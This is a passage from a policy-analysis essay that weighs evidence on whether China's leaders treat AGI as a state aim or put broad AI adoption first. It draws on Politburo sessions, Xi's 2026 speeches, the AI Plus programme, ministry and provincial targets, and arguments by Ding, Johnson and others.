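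On 30 January the Politburo studied "future industries", which Beijing hopes will matter commercially in a decade or so. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave the lecture. In Xinhua's summary, which the Washington think tank CSIS published as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi again talks of "seizing the high ground", this time in science, technology and industry together. He did not name AI. He warned that such industries take a long time to grow and carry high market risks, and he wanted officials to evaluate technical approaches scientifically before backing them. He also wanted companies to lead and industry to set the questions for scientists to answer.

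Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) gives nuclear fusion, quantum computers and AI in robots as examples of what the leaders had in mind, and describes the approach as a long game. AGI would fit well in a session on distant and uncertain technologies, so its absence suggests that it isn't prominent in the leaders' long-term thinking, but only weakly, because the summary names hardly any technologies.

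Trivium China also calculates that technology has taken up about a quarter of this Politburo's study sessions, compared with around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. Reaching a quarter requires counting borderline topics such as the governance of online content, because only four titles on the official list of sessions since October 2022 are plainly about science or technology: basic research, new energy, AI and future industries. The list runs to the end of April 2026 and includes only one session on AI, which Zheng addressed. Over the same period the leaders also studied employment, border history and the Party's rules against extravagance.

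Li Qiang held a study session on AI for the State Council on 11 February. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that he asked for large-scale commercial use, stronger governance and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity. Xi's published remarks from April 2025 cover data and computing power but not electricity. Li also wanted forward-looking plans for "new technologies and pathways", but did not say what they should achieve. In Xinhua's English report he did not mention rivals or self-reliance, and he asked for more technological exchange with other countries.

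The lecturer at Li's session was Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains large models. Toner had taken the choice of Zheng in 2025 as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest kinds of AI. By the same reasoning, the choice of Zhou ten months later would show that the State Council was interested in them. But the State Council may only have wanted someone who could explain what such models cost to run.

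### Xi's speech to the scientists in July 2026

After the Five-Year Plan came out in March 2026, Xi had several opportunities to take up its clause on general AI. Cao's *Xi: Strengthen basic research* (2026) reports that he asked for more original innovation at a symposium on basic research in Shanghai on 30 April. He gave a more important speech on 8 July to the two national science academies and the China Association for Science and Technology, whose members would have to explore the paths to general AI. He gave them six instructions for the five years of the plan. Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that follows the Party's main paper, translated nearly all of the speech in *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*.

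Xi began the passage on AI by saying that the technology was flourishing. He described it as resting on data, computing power and algorithms, and on theory from neuroscience, cognitive science and mathematics. He said its distinguishing features included people and machines working together and different fields being combined. He called the situation both an inspiration and a source of pressure, and said China had to become self-reliant faster to be a leading scientific power by 2035. That date was for science in general, and he gave none for AI.

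In his instructions for research, Xi listed AI with quantum technology and the life sciences as frontier fields. He put chips and advanced manufacturing in a second group of key fields, and the deep sea, space and the deep earth in a third. The state was to plan major projects for all of them together. Xi wanted innovation to be aimed at practical uses and complained that too few research results reached industry. He told local governments not to chase fashionable topics or duplicate one another's work. China's research spending had reached 2.8 per cent of its economy in 2025, above the OECD average for the first time, but he said some of the money was being wasted.

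The sixth instruction was about ethics and security. Xi said that AI and other frontier technologies were increasingly a "double-edged sword". He repeated the 2025 request for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added a demand for better protection of critical sites and facilities. The 2025 request had appeared in a Politburo summary, and its repetition in a speech under Xi's own name suggests that it was becoming a standard part of policy.

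The Chinese text of the speech does not contain the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This omission is better evidence than the one in April 2025, because it comes from a complete speech, to the most relevant audience, four months after the phrase entered the national plan. Wang proposes judging a new phrase by who takes it up afterwards, and Xi had an obvious chance to do so. Still, he did not mention large models or agents either, and the speech had to cover fields ranging from crop breeding to lunar exploration. The omission shows that general AI was not among the things he most wanted scientists to remember, but not that he opposed the clause.

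Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, made the most explicit reference to rivalry that week. He told the China Association for Science and Technology that the leadership was working amid intense and complex "major-country competition". He also said that China had seized the commanding heights in some strategic technologies, naming space, biotechnology and supercomputing. He listed AI separately, among basic fields where breakthroughs were continuing. Xi addressed his keynote speech in Shanghai on 17 July to foreign governments, so it belongs with China's diplomacy.

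### Two meetings on 30 July

At a meeting on the economy on 30 July 2026, the Politburo called for deeper implementation of AI Plus, new forms of an "intelligent economy" and a better system of AI governance, according to a Xinhua text reprinted by the financial news outlet Yicai. It also called for stable long-term support for basic research. The passage on AI does not mention general AI, a phrase the Politburo used at its April 2023 meeting on the economy.

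In the afternoon the members held a study session on modernising the armed forces, with a lecture by Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office. Xi asked for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, and for an "intelligentised" military system to be built step by step. He said fighting power was always the standard for judging progress. Xinhua's report of the session does not mention general AI.

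The published summary covers drones, networks and realistic training, but not AGI. If Xi believed that AGI would decide the balance of power, one might expect him to raise it with the people who plan for war. However, the summary is weak evidence of what the members discussed, because Chinese censors guard military planning more closely than almost any other subject.

### Competitive language is common, but it isn't about AGI

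The table marks the main themes of each statement that has a full text or a reasonably detailed report. It includes the Politburo's April 2023 meeting for comparison.

| Statement | Competition | Application | Self-reliance | Risk | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo session on AI, October 2018 | Yes, global technological competition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | No | No | Yes, for science and technology in general | Yes | Yes |
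| Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | Yes, "superiority" or "advantage" in AI | Yes, in the opening instruction | Yes, with chips and software named | Yes, "unprecedented" | No |
| Xi to ministers, January 2026 | Yes, global competitiveness | Yes | Yes | Only of wasted money | Not reported |
| Politburo session on future industries, January 2026 | Yes, the "high ground" | Yes | Partly, through core technologies | Yes, in general terms | No |
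| Li Qiang to the State Council, February 2026 | No | Yes | No | Only as governance | No |
| Xi to the science academies, July 2026 | Yes, national "core competitiveness" | Yes | Yes | Yes, "double-edged sword" | No |
| Politburo session on the military, July 2026 | Yes, fighting power | Yes, military | No | No | No |

Application is the most consistent theme, which supports the view that the leadership cares most about diffusion. But Xi says the same about nearly all of Chinese science. He has long complained that research doesn't reach factories, and he repeated this in July 2026 about every field at once. When he says "application-oriented", he is therefore partly trying to correct the habits of Chinese universities by telling scientists not to stop at publishing papers. That advice would make sense whether or not he also wanted AGI.

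The table also contains some evidence for the opposite reading. Xi keeps asking for breakthroughs in basic theory and complaining that China does too little original work. In July 2026 he said that the country was turning from a participant in world science into a pioneer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing would be content to let Americans make the discoveries and copy them a few months later. Chinese companies may see themselves as fast followers, but Xi evidently doesn't want China to remain one. He wants it to lead in science and industry as a whole, with AI as an important part.

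The Politburo held a study session on blockchain in October 2019, where Xi said that China should be at the forefront of blockchain theory, occupy the commanding heights of innovation and gain new industrial advantages. It held another on quantum technology a year later. Xi uses this vocabulary for any technology he considers important, even though it sounds like a race to AGI when the subject is AI. Chinese companies and local governments responded to the blockchain session with a burst of activity, but nobody now argues that Xi believed the first country to master blockchain would dominate the rest.

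If Xi thought AI was fundamentally different from other technologies, he would probably single it out, perhaps with its own deadline or institution. He has done so a little, since AI has had two Politburo sessions and he has used the strong word "epoch-making" for it. But in both January and July 2026 he grouped AI with quantum technology and the life sciences, and the only deadline he gave in July was for science in general. His domestic statements are good evidence that he wants China to lead in AI and stop depending on foreign chips. They give very little support to the idea that he wants AGI as a goal in itself, and he never argues in them that reaching it first would bring a lasting advantage.

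### How much the public texts can show

The published records of these statements vary in how closely they follow the leaders' words. *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the People's Publishing House issued the July 2026 speech as a booklet, so the booklet's wording is what the leadership wants officials to study. The Politburo's study sessions are available only in Xinhua's edited summaries, and Li's February session only in a few sentences in English.

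Repeated quotations can also mislead. China Central Television opened its July 2026 article with Xi's sentence about winning the initiative in global technological competition, and gave no date for it. The sentence was nearly eight years old, but a reader could easily take it for a new declaration made at the height of the AI boom. The next paragraph described a street in Shenzhen where drones spot hazards and robots sort shop orders, which the broadcaster apparently considered a good example of winning. The continued use of old wording shows that the leadership has not abandoned it, but not that the leadership has drawn new conclusions from what AI can now do.

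The public record does not show what Xi privately thinks about AGI. He may have had unpublished briefings on it, and if he believed AGI would bring a decisive advantage, he would have good reason not to say so while asking foreign governments to cooperate on AI. But the people who allocate chips and money would still have to learn of that belief and act on it at a scale that is difficult to hide.

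## AI Plus and the argument that adoption comes first

The most detailed orders Chinese officials have received about AI concern its adoption. The State Council gave them in the AI Plus document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which it dated 21 August and published five days later. Most people who think Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI now rely on this text, so its exact wording matters. CSET has published a full English translation.

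### What the State Council asked for

The State Council wants AI integrated with six fields:

- science and technology, through AI-driven research, large scientific models and shared datasets;
- industry, including farms and services as well as factories;
- consumption, from AI phones and cars to housekeeping and childcare;
- people's livelihoods, meaning work, schooling, health care and even companionship;
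- governance, including city management, policing, disaster response and pollution control;
- global cooperation, with help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations.

The State Council's AI Plus document covers nearly everything a government does, down to crop breeding and research in philosophy, and does not rank the fields. Almost any official could find something in it to carry out, and the State Council probably intended this.

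The rest of the document deals with what adoption needs: better models, data, computing power, places to test applications, open-source software, trained people, money and law, and safety.

The numerical targets cover only part of the programme. The "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Terminal devices include phones, cars and watches. By 2035 China aims to have "fully entered the new intelligent economy and smart society development stage", but the programme gives no figure for this.

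The Chinese text is looser than the translation because it adds *deng* (等), "and so on", after the agents, so the category is terminals, agents and other applications. The State Council also doesn't specify what the percentages are of. They could refer to people, households, firms or devices sold. If owning a phone with a built-in AI assistant counts, China could get much of the way to 70 per cent just through people replacing their phones.

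Foreign writers have often overstated the targets. VandeHei described the 2030 figure as a goal of integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, applied both percentages to AI's integration with the six fields, which is a separate goal for 2027 that the State Council gave no number for.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, considers the percentages aspirational. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, which she wrote shortly before the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, reports the view that the leadership uses such numbers to show Party officials and companies where to direct their efforts. If so, the percentages are good evidence of what the leadership wants people to work on, but nobody could say with confidence in 2027 whether China had met them.

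### Ministries, state firms and provinces

The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, in charge of coordination. The council told every region and department to fit the programme to local conditions and to copy what worked elsewhere. It named no other ministry and set no budget, but it listed tools such as government purchasing, long-term state capital and rules that allow for failed trials.

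Ministries then wrote plans for their own sectors, including an *"AI + Education" Action Plan* and an energy plan that CSET describes as a spin-off of AI Plus. The energy plan covers uses such as predicting when equipment will fail and replacing people in dangerous coal-mining jobs. In January 2026, China Electronics News's *深化AI与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化* (2026) carried the industry ministry's explanation of its plan to combine AI with networked factory equipment. The ministry justified the plan with a phrase from the State Council's document.

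State-owned firms invest in AI, and the State Council wants better ways to evaluate those investments and manage their risks. The firms are also meant to be early customers, since the industry ministry asks the large ones owned by the central government to go first and open their operations to AI on a large scale.

Provincial governments tend to promise more than Beijing asks. Chongqing's AI Plus plan of December 2025 sets an adoption target of over 70 per cent by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and over 80 per cent by 2027. For 2030, the city's later AI plan matches the national target of over 90 per cent. Promising to beat a national target is a way to show loyalty, and it carries little risk when the target has no clear denominator.

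Local governments fund the same priorities. American Affairs describes cities trying to outbid one another with "compute vouchers", which typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power for AI training. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source, but five times as much for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. In July 2025 Xi questioned the rush, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

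### Manufacturing, from the ministry to the factory floor

The State Council's document has little more than a paragraph on manufacturing, with no numbers. Factories are to use AI in design, pilot testing, production, service and operations, and to get better industrial software.

The numbers came from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which wrote a plan with seven other central bodies and posted it in January 2026. According to MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), China should have the following by 2027:

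- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing;
- 1,000 AI agents for industry;
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets;
- 500 typical applications that other firms can copy;
- 1,000 companies that serve as models for the rest.

Officials can count all of these, but none shows what share of factories uses AI. The ministry's main targets for 2027 don't include the 70 per cent figure.

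The ministry will start by listing the data that industry models need, publishing guidelines for collecting it, and encouraging firms to appoint chief data officers. Companies then use the data to train models for their own industries, and local governments subsidise small firms that want to use those models. The ministry also wants teams of experts to visit industrial parks and large models to be ranked publicly at regular intervals.

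Local plans are often less about AI than their titles suggest. Chongqing's plan for AI in manufacturing, released five days after the date on the ministry's plan, calls for digital design tools in 90 per cent of the city's larger firms and numerical control in 75 per cent of key production processes by 2027. Numerically controlled machines follow a program and don't need AI. Shanghai's target is more directly about AI. The Shanghai economy and informatization commission's *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025), dated ten days before the State Council's document, aims for 3,000 manufacturers to use intelligent applications within three years. So AI Plus partly gave a national name to work that cities had already begun.

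In Jiangsu, companies rate their own use of AI as entry-level, basic or advanced, using a reference table from the province. For product design, the entry-level description begins with introducing assisted-design software. Officials consider the ratings when choosing which firms to recognise as higher-grade "smart factories", so firms have a reason to rate themselves generously.

Factories often use AI for quite specific tasks. The National Bureau of Statistics' survey team in Hefei visited a fibre maker with largely automated production that uses AI image recognition to check finished bundles of fibre for impurities and rough edges. Under the city's programme, AI inspection stations have also checked more than 3 million large household appliances. Companies can do this useful work without a frontier model.

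### How many manufacturers use AI, and what counts as using it

On 26 August 2026, a year after AI Plus was published, MIIT held a press conference on its plans for the next five years. Xinhua reported that over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers were "covered" by AI technology. In the transcript in China Electronics News, the ministry's planning director, Yao Jun, called the same figure the "application penetration rate". "Larger" means above an official size threshold, usually 20 million yuan (about 3 million dollars) of annual revenue for industry, so the figure excludes small workshops.

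Officials had already used the figure of over 30% twice in July. Jiemian's *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%* (2026) reports it as the AI adoption rate among industrial firms above a set size, and Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026) reports it as the rate among manufacturers above a set size. In October the statistics bureau gave a slightly higher figure, over one third, for the use of AI in key scenarios in manufacturing, according to Yicai's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026).

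| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | What it describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | MIIT | Use of AI among larger industrial firms | Over 30% |
| 20 July | MIIT | Use of AI among larger manufacturers | Over 30% |
| 26 August | MIIT | Larger manufacturers "covered" by AI, or the penetration rate among them | Over 30% |
| 19 October | National Bureau of Statistics | Use of AI in "key scenarios" in larger manufacturing | Over one third |

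Industrial firms include mines and power companies as well as manufacturers, so the first two rows describe different groups. The October figure may reflect growth since August or only a difference in what was measured.

None of these reports defines "using" AI. The best official guide is probably the statistics bureau's annual questionnaire for 2025, which goes to industrial firms above the threshold and to many builders, shops, hotels and service companies. It asks which AI technologies a firm uses, such as speech recognition, image recognition or driverless vehicles, and for what. The listed purposes include sorting defective products automatically and planning delivery routes, but also machine translation, drafting documents by dictation, and recognising users' faces for network security. The definition of AI explicitly includes chatbots. A separate question on cloud computing excludes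 free services, but the questions on AI do not.

MIIT has not said that its 30 per cent figure comes from this questionnaire. If it does, or if the ministry uses a similar definition, a manufacturer whose export office uses machine translation for emails could count as an AI adopter, as could one whose production line runs on AI.

Older digital technology has spread much further than AI. By December 2025, 89.6 per cent of major industrial firms had carried out digital upgrades, according to a state research institute quoted in Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). Most large firms therefore have the computers and data that AI needs, but only about a third use AI, even by what may be a generous definition.

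The leading factories are far ahead of the rest. According to the August figures, factories at the highest official smart-factory grade use AI in more than 70 per cent of their business activities. But in the October count, only about 500 factories were at the "excellent" grade, compared with some 9,000 at the "advanced" grade and 56,000 at the basic one.

Less information is available about results. In the Hefei survey of 200 manufacturers, 44 per cent said that AI had reduced their costs, by 7.1 per cent on average. The national average is likely to be lower, because Hefei has spent heavily on AI and its firms were reporting their own savings. In the port city of Qingdao, another team from the statistics bureau found AI products in half of the medical institutions it surveyed. Arcesati suggests that output per worker is a better measure than the number of robots, but the August figures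 don't include that measure for AI.

The companies that sell AI are growing quickly. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports an estimate by the same state institute. The 2017 plan set a goal of a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030. If the two figures cover the same businesses, China reached that goal about five years early.

### The argument of those who put adoption first

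Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this argument before AI Plus existed. An audience member at a Washington event had asked why Xi tolerated America's lead, given American companies' claims that AI would transform the economy. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) replied in effect that Chinese policymakers were in a different contest, to build AI into the whole economy as fast as possible. His main evidence was the wording on AI applications in the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session. He also cited ChinaTalk's observation that most delegates to the 2024 session of the national legislature considered AGI distant and detached from China's economic reality, although some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" the year before.

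Legislative delegates do not set AI policy, and their change of mood within a year suggests that their views were not very settled. But four months after Rinehart's prediction, the State Council produced a programme much like the one he had described, and The Wire China made a case similar to his the following month.

Later versions of the argument are more careful. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, written after the Five-Year Plan came out in March 2026, describes Beijing as prioritising broad deployment "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation". This is much easier to defend than Rinehart's claim, because "exclusively" allows for a good deal of frontier work.

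According to Brookings, Chinese companies work on efficiency because American chip controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for them to match their American rivals' computing power. Brookings says government policy separately steers them towards adoption and towards AI in cars, phones and robots. If the companies get more chips, they may stop economising, but a government that sincerely prefers adoption would probably keep steering them towards it.

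American Affairs argues that Beijing's focus on adoption is sincere, suggesting that the Chinese state has judged that AI's long-run benefits will go to those who apply it. It points out that the AI Plus document mentions neither competition nor the United States. Arcesati doesn't think a focus on adoption makes Beijing relaxed about rivalry. She writes that the Party treats AI both as a global public good and as the ultimate weapon in international competition. She also doubts that the adoption campaign will work, because local governments are short of cash and many AI companies are struggling to make a profit.

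### Jeffrey Ding's theory of how technology makes countries powerful

The economic theory behind the adoption argument comes mostly from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding asks why industrial revolutions have changed which country is strongest. He thinks a common explanation is mostly wrong for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over time and can be used in almost every industry. In that explanation, one country invents and dominates a new industry, earns large profits from it while others catch up, and turns those profits into power.

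His argument has three steps. First, a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity much, because factories, firms and skills have to change around it, so other countries have time to close an early lead in inventing it. Second, most of the gain comes from small improvements across many industries rather than from large profits in the industry that makes the technology. Third, those improvements depend more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones. The country that trains many engineers and connects them to industry therefore gets the most from the technology, wherever it was invented.

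Ding tests this against historical cases. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by a broad system for training mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues this was because the United States was better at spreading computing through the rest of its economy.

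If AI is like electricity, a country could let its rival invent AGI and still gain more from it by using it better. A government that believed this would write a policy like AI Plus. Ding himself, however, has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than its record of invention suggests, so AI Plus could also be an attempt to correct that weakness. Companies such as DeepSeek build ambitious models without being told to, but a fibre maker in Hefei may need more encouragement to adopt AI.

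The theory is about which policies make countries powerful, so it could be correct even if nobody in Beijing believed it. The closest Chinese counterpart comes from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that after a breakthrough, large numbers of engineers who can apply it matter more than elite researchers. An article in *American Affairs* describes this as perhaps the most influential Chinese view of AI, but warns against assuming that the government shares it.

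The comparison with electricity could also fail for AGI. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, which is why the number of engineers mattered so much. A system able to do most intellectual work could do much of the redesigning itself. Diffusion might then take years instead of decades, and an early lead would be worth more. Ding's theory would still partly hold, because machines, regulation and physical construction would take time. American Affairs calls moving from the virtual world to physical production the hardest step, and says China is better placed to make it.

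### Reasons at home

China has domestic problems that would make AI adoption attractive even if the United States had no AI industry. Its population has fallen for four years in a row, and VandeHei notes that nearly as many people in China are over 60 as live in the United States. Robots and software could do some of the work of people who retire. China's annual output of industrial robots rose from 218,000 to 773,000 during the previous five-year plan, and the State Council wants AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.

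Growth is another reason. House prices have fallen for about five years and consumers are reluctant to spend, which helps explain why an AI programme has a chapter on consumption. The leadership also hopes AI will raise total factor productivity, the part of economic output that doesn't come from adding workers or machines. China depends on this more each year because its workforce is shrinking.

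Employment complicates the case for adoption. China is running short of workers overall, yet unemployment among young people was 19 per cent in August 2026. AI can replace retiring welders, but it may also replace graduates in entry-level office jobs. The State Council asked for AI to be used to help assess risks to employment, and for innovation resources to go where they create many jobs. These instructions suggest that officials want adoption at a pace they can manage.

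Political control is also a factor. The governance chapter of AI Plus covers policing, early warning of threats to public order, and the identification of information online. Arcesati describes a Party that hopes AI will help it predict crime and protests. VandeHei thinks officials worry most about AI turning against the regime. A leadership with that fear has a reason to prefer many supervised applications to one system whose abilities it can't predict.

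These domestic reasons are enough to explain AI Plus without any theory about AGI, which supports the adoption reading. However, AGI would also help with most of the same problems. Machines that do most intellectual work would be very useful to a government worried about a shrinking workforce, for example, so these reasons don't show that Beijing is uninterested in AGI.

### How far AI Plus counts against a race

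Adoption targets don't rule out frontier ambitions, and the adoption plans include some frontier research. In the AI Plus document, the State Council asks for new model architectures, exploration of several technical routes and faster breakthroughs in the technology for very large computing clusters. MIIT's manufacturing plan includes chips for training models, along with laboratories for "brain-inspired intelligence" and "world models", which are AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The ministry repeated these research goals alongside the adoption figures at the August 2026 press conference. The research goals are a small part of both plans, and the passages containing them do not mention AGI. Seven months after the AI Plus document, the Five-Year Plan called only for an assessment of whether to build very large computing clusters.

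Adoption may also help research. Factories that use AI produce data, and MIIT wants companies to train better models on it. Some Chinese researchers believe that AI will become general only by learning from the physical world. If they are right, robots on production lines would be a step towards AGI. But the ministry gives industrial reasons for its plan, and one can read an AGI motive into almost any robot programme.

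Adoption also needs good models, especially for agents, because errors add up over a long task. If an agent completes each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the figure is about 82 per cent. A government that wants agents nearly everywhere by 2030 therefore has a strong interest in better models.

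A strategy built on adoption doesn't require China to have advanced models first. VandeHei puts the best Chinese models about half a year behind the American frontier. That delay would matter little to a factory planning its equipment for 2030, but it could decide a race for a decisive advantage. The adoption reading and the race reading therefore differ most over how much Beijing would give up to close that gap. According to Brookings, after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have wanted the chips sooner, although it might also have feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

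The most serious weakness in the adoption argument is that AI Plus, a document from August 2025, can't show what China's leaders expect of AGI in late 2026. Lee thought in 2018 that AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. If the leaders wrote AI Plus with a similar expectation, their preference for applications rested on a forecast, and they could drop it when the forecast changed. American Affairs gives new reasons to think that Party officials take superintelligence seriously, and concludes that the central government has not yet settled on a single approach. That seems more accurate than saying that Beijing has chosen adoption over AGI, since there is no sign that it has had to choose between them.

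Even so, AI Plus is considerable evidence about the leaders' priorities. Ministries, cities and state firms have written plans for it, officials count the results, and companies get money for taking part. The Five-Year Plan's clause on general AI has no comparable targets. For now, a Chinese official who wants promotion has much more to gain from smart factories than from AGI.

### What would count against the adoption reading

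Several developments would make it harder to believe that adoption comes first:

- **A dated and funded task for AGI.** A ministry plan with a deadline, named laboratories and a budget would go well beyond "exploring" paths.
- **Moving scarce chips from users to training.** If officials took computing power away from factories, hospitals and commercial services to train one or two very large models, they would be giving up adoption for capability.
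- **An order to stop releasing the best models.** AI Plus supports open-source AI, and even encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to it. A state that expected a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its strongest models secret. Fear of misuse could produce the same order, so the stated reason and the treatment of weaker models would matter.
- **Different rewards for officials.** If provincial leaders began to compete over the capability of local models instead of the number of smart factories, the incentives described here would have changed.
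- **Accepting costs at home.** Beijing might tolerate heavy job losses or looser political control of AI in exchange for faster progress at the frontier. Both would conflict with the domestic reasons for adoption.

Missing the 70 per cent target in 2027 would not be evidence against the argument that adoption comes first. Governments often miss targets they care about, and a disappointing result might lead Beijing to push adoption harder.

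## The argument that AGI is already a state aim

Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that Chinese officials regard AI adoption as part of the way to AGI. In his account, the Party wants AI throughout the economy because it brings growth and political legitimacy, and it wants breakthroughs in general models because they would give China a capability of its own. Adoption and breakthroughs help each other, so the priority officials give to adoption, in factories for example, is not evidence against an ambition to build AGI.

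Johnson thinks China pursues both efforts through the "new national system", the Party's name for concentrating state, company and research resources on chosen technologies. The state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards. Firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the results into products on a large scale.

### What the Jamestown article relies on

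In Johnson's account, national leaders set frontier goals in 2017 and 2018, local governments tried out AGI programmes from 2020, and the central government built AGI into industrial policy in 2025. His evidence comes from bodies with very different levels of authority.

| Item | Level | Use of the Chinese phrase for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan of 2017 | National policy | Once, in a list of research topics |
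| Politburo sessions on AI, 2018 and 2025 | National leadership | None in the official summaries |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | National ministry | None in the passages Johnson quotes |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | National policy | Apparently none |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, 2020 | City institute with ministry support | In its name |
| Software centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2024 | State research institute | In its name |
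| Beijing's measures, May 2023 | Local policy | In the title |
| Competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, December 2023 | Local events | In their names |
| Shanghai's call for projects, April 2025 | Local policy | In the title |
| Alibaba's stated goal and the investment firm Shanda's AGI venture, 2025 | Companies | Alibaba uses the English abbreviation |

The phrase is common in the local and institutional items and nearly absent from the national ones, where Johnson relies on inference. He writes that Xi's 2018 remarks "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and he calls Xi's 2025 remarks a tacit endorsement. At the June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry (MIIT) told officials to coordinate general-purpose and industry-specific large models. Johnson concludes that the ministry had made AGI part of national industrial strategy. But companies were already selling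 general-purpose large models, and the Five-Year Plan later dealt with them separately from general AI.

The examples of company activity add little to the argument. Shanda recruited a Tsinghua University professor to build a competitor to DeepSeek. Johnson treats this as private capital following the Party's priorities, but DeepSeek's recent fame was probably enough to motivate an investor without any prompting from the Party.

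Johnson's predictions are a fairer test of his argument than his choice of quotations. He expected more prescriptive targets for computing, model capability and the use of agents. The ministry's manufacturing plan of January 2026 set a target for agents, and general AI entered the Five-Year Plan two months later. Both support his argument, but the planners set no target for model capability or very large computing clusters.

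He is right that adoption and AGI are compatible. This weakens any argument that AI Plus rules out an AGI programme, but it doesn't show that such a programme exists.

### Better national evidence

Johnson could have made a stronger case by citing national sources. His article doesn't mention the Politburo's April 2023 sentence about attaching importance to general AI, which was the most authoritative use of the phrase when he wrote.

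It also leaves out a national competition that followed four months later. In *关于组织开展2023年未来产业* (2023), MIIT invited organisations to take on tasks in the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and general AI. The ministry would admit up to five entrants for each task, give them no more than two years, and then pick up to three winners with help from outside testers. It asked the bodies that nominated entrants to support them with money and resources.

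Here, a central ministry used the phrase for something it wanted people to build. However, the sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate points out that the general AI projects were meant to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI processors by 2025, and that the ministry put AGI in the same list as the metaverse. A ministry that believed AGI would decide the balance of power would probably not have treated it as one of four promising industries.

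National research funding is further evidence. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, invited proposals on "humanlike cognitive learning" and on agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET call this document an AGI guide. Its title refers instead to "explainable, generalizable next-generation AI", but the research it describes is close to what many scientists mean by AGI.

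### Beijing's programme

The city of Beijing published 21 measures on general AI in late May 2023, a month after the Politburo's sentence. The official English version (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) translates "general AI" as AGI throughout. The first ten measures are about computing power, data and large models. The eleventh is to seek new paths towards AGI, through general-purpose agents, AI in physical bodies and AI modelled on the brain. Six more deal with government services, medicine, science, finance, self-driving cars and city management.

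In finance, the city wanted "AGI technologies" to be used for risk control, investment advice and customer support. Officials can't have been planning for banks in 2023 to handle customer support with a machine that matched people at most intellectual work, so they evidently meant large models in most of the document and something more ambitious in the eleventh measure. In CSET's translation of the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), the same measures are about "general purpose" AI. The city also presented its AI adoption work in that plan partly as a way of carrying out the 2023 measures.

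The city offered computing power, though the 21 measures specify no sums of money. Heide describes a companion plan in which Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre would pool and subsidise computing for the city's model developers. Officials called the need for computing power urgent and planned to draw on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei as well. They also formed a partnership of nine initial members to share training data, and wanted research on making models follow human intentions.

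Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, reports that a second Beijing policy set a financial target for the industry as a whole, aiming for core AI industries worth 300 billion yuan (42.3 billion dollars) by 2025.

In November 2023 Beijing opened a humanoid robot centre, which became a joint national and local institution a year later. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) credits the centre with a robot platform, software for controlling robots and a large standardised dataset for training them. A city plan of February 2025 called for about 10,000 robots with embodied AI and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan. These are substantial results for robotics, but whether they are also progress towards AGI depends on a disputed theory of intelligence.

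### Shanghai and the provinces

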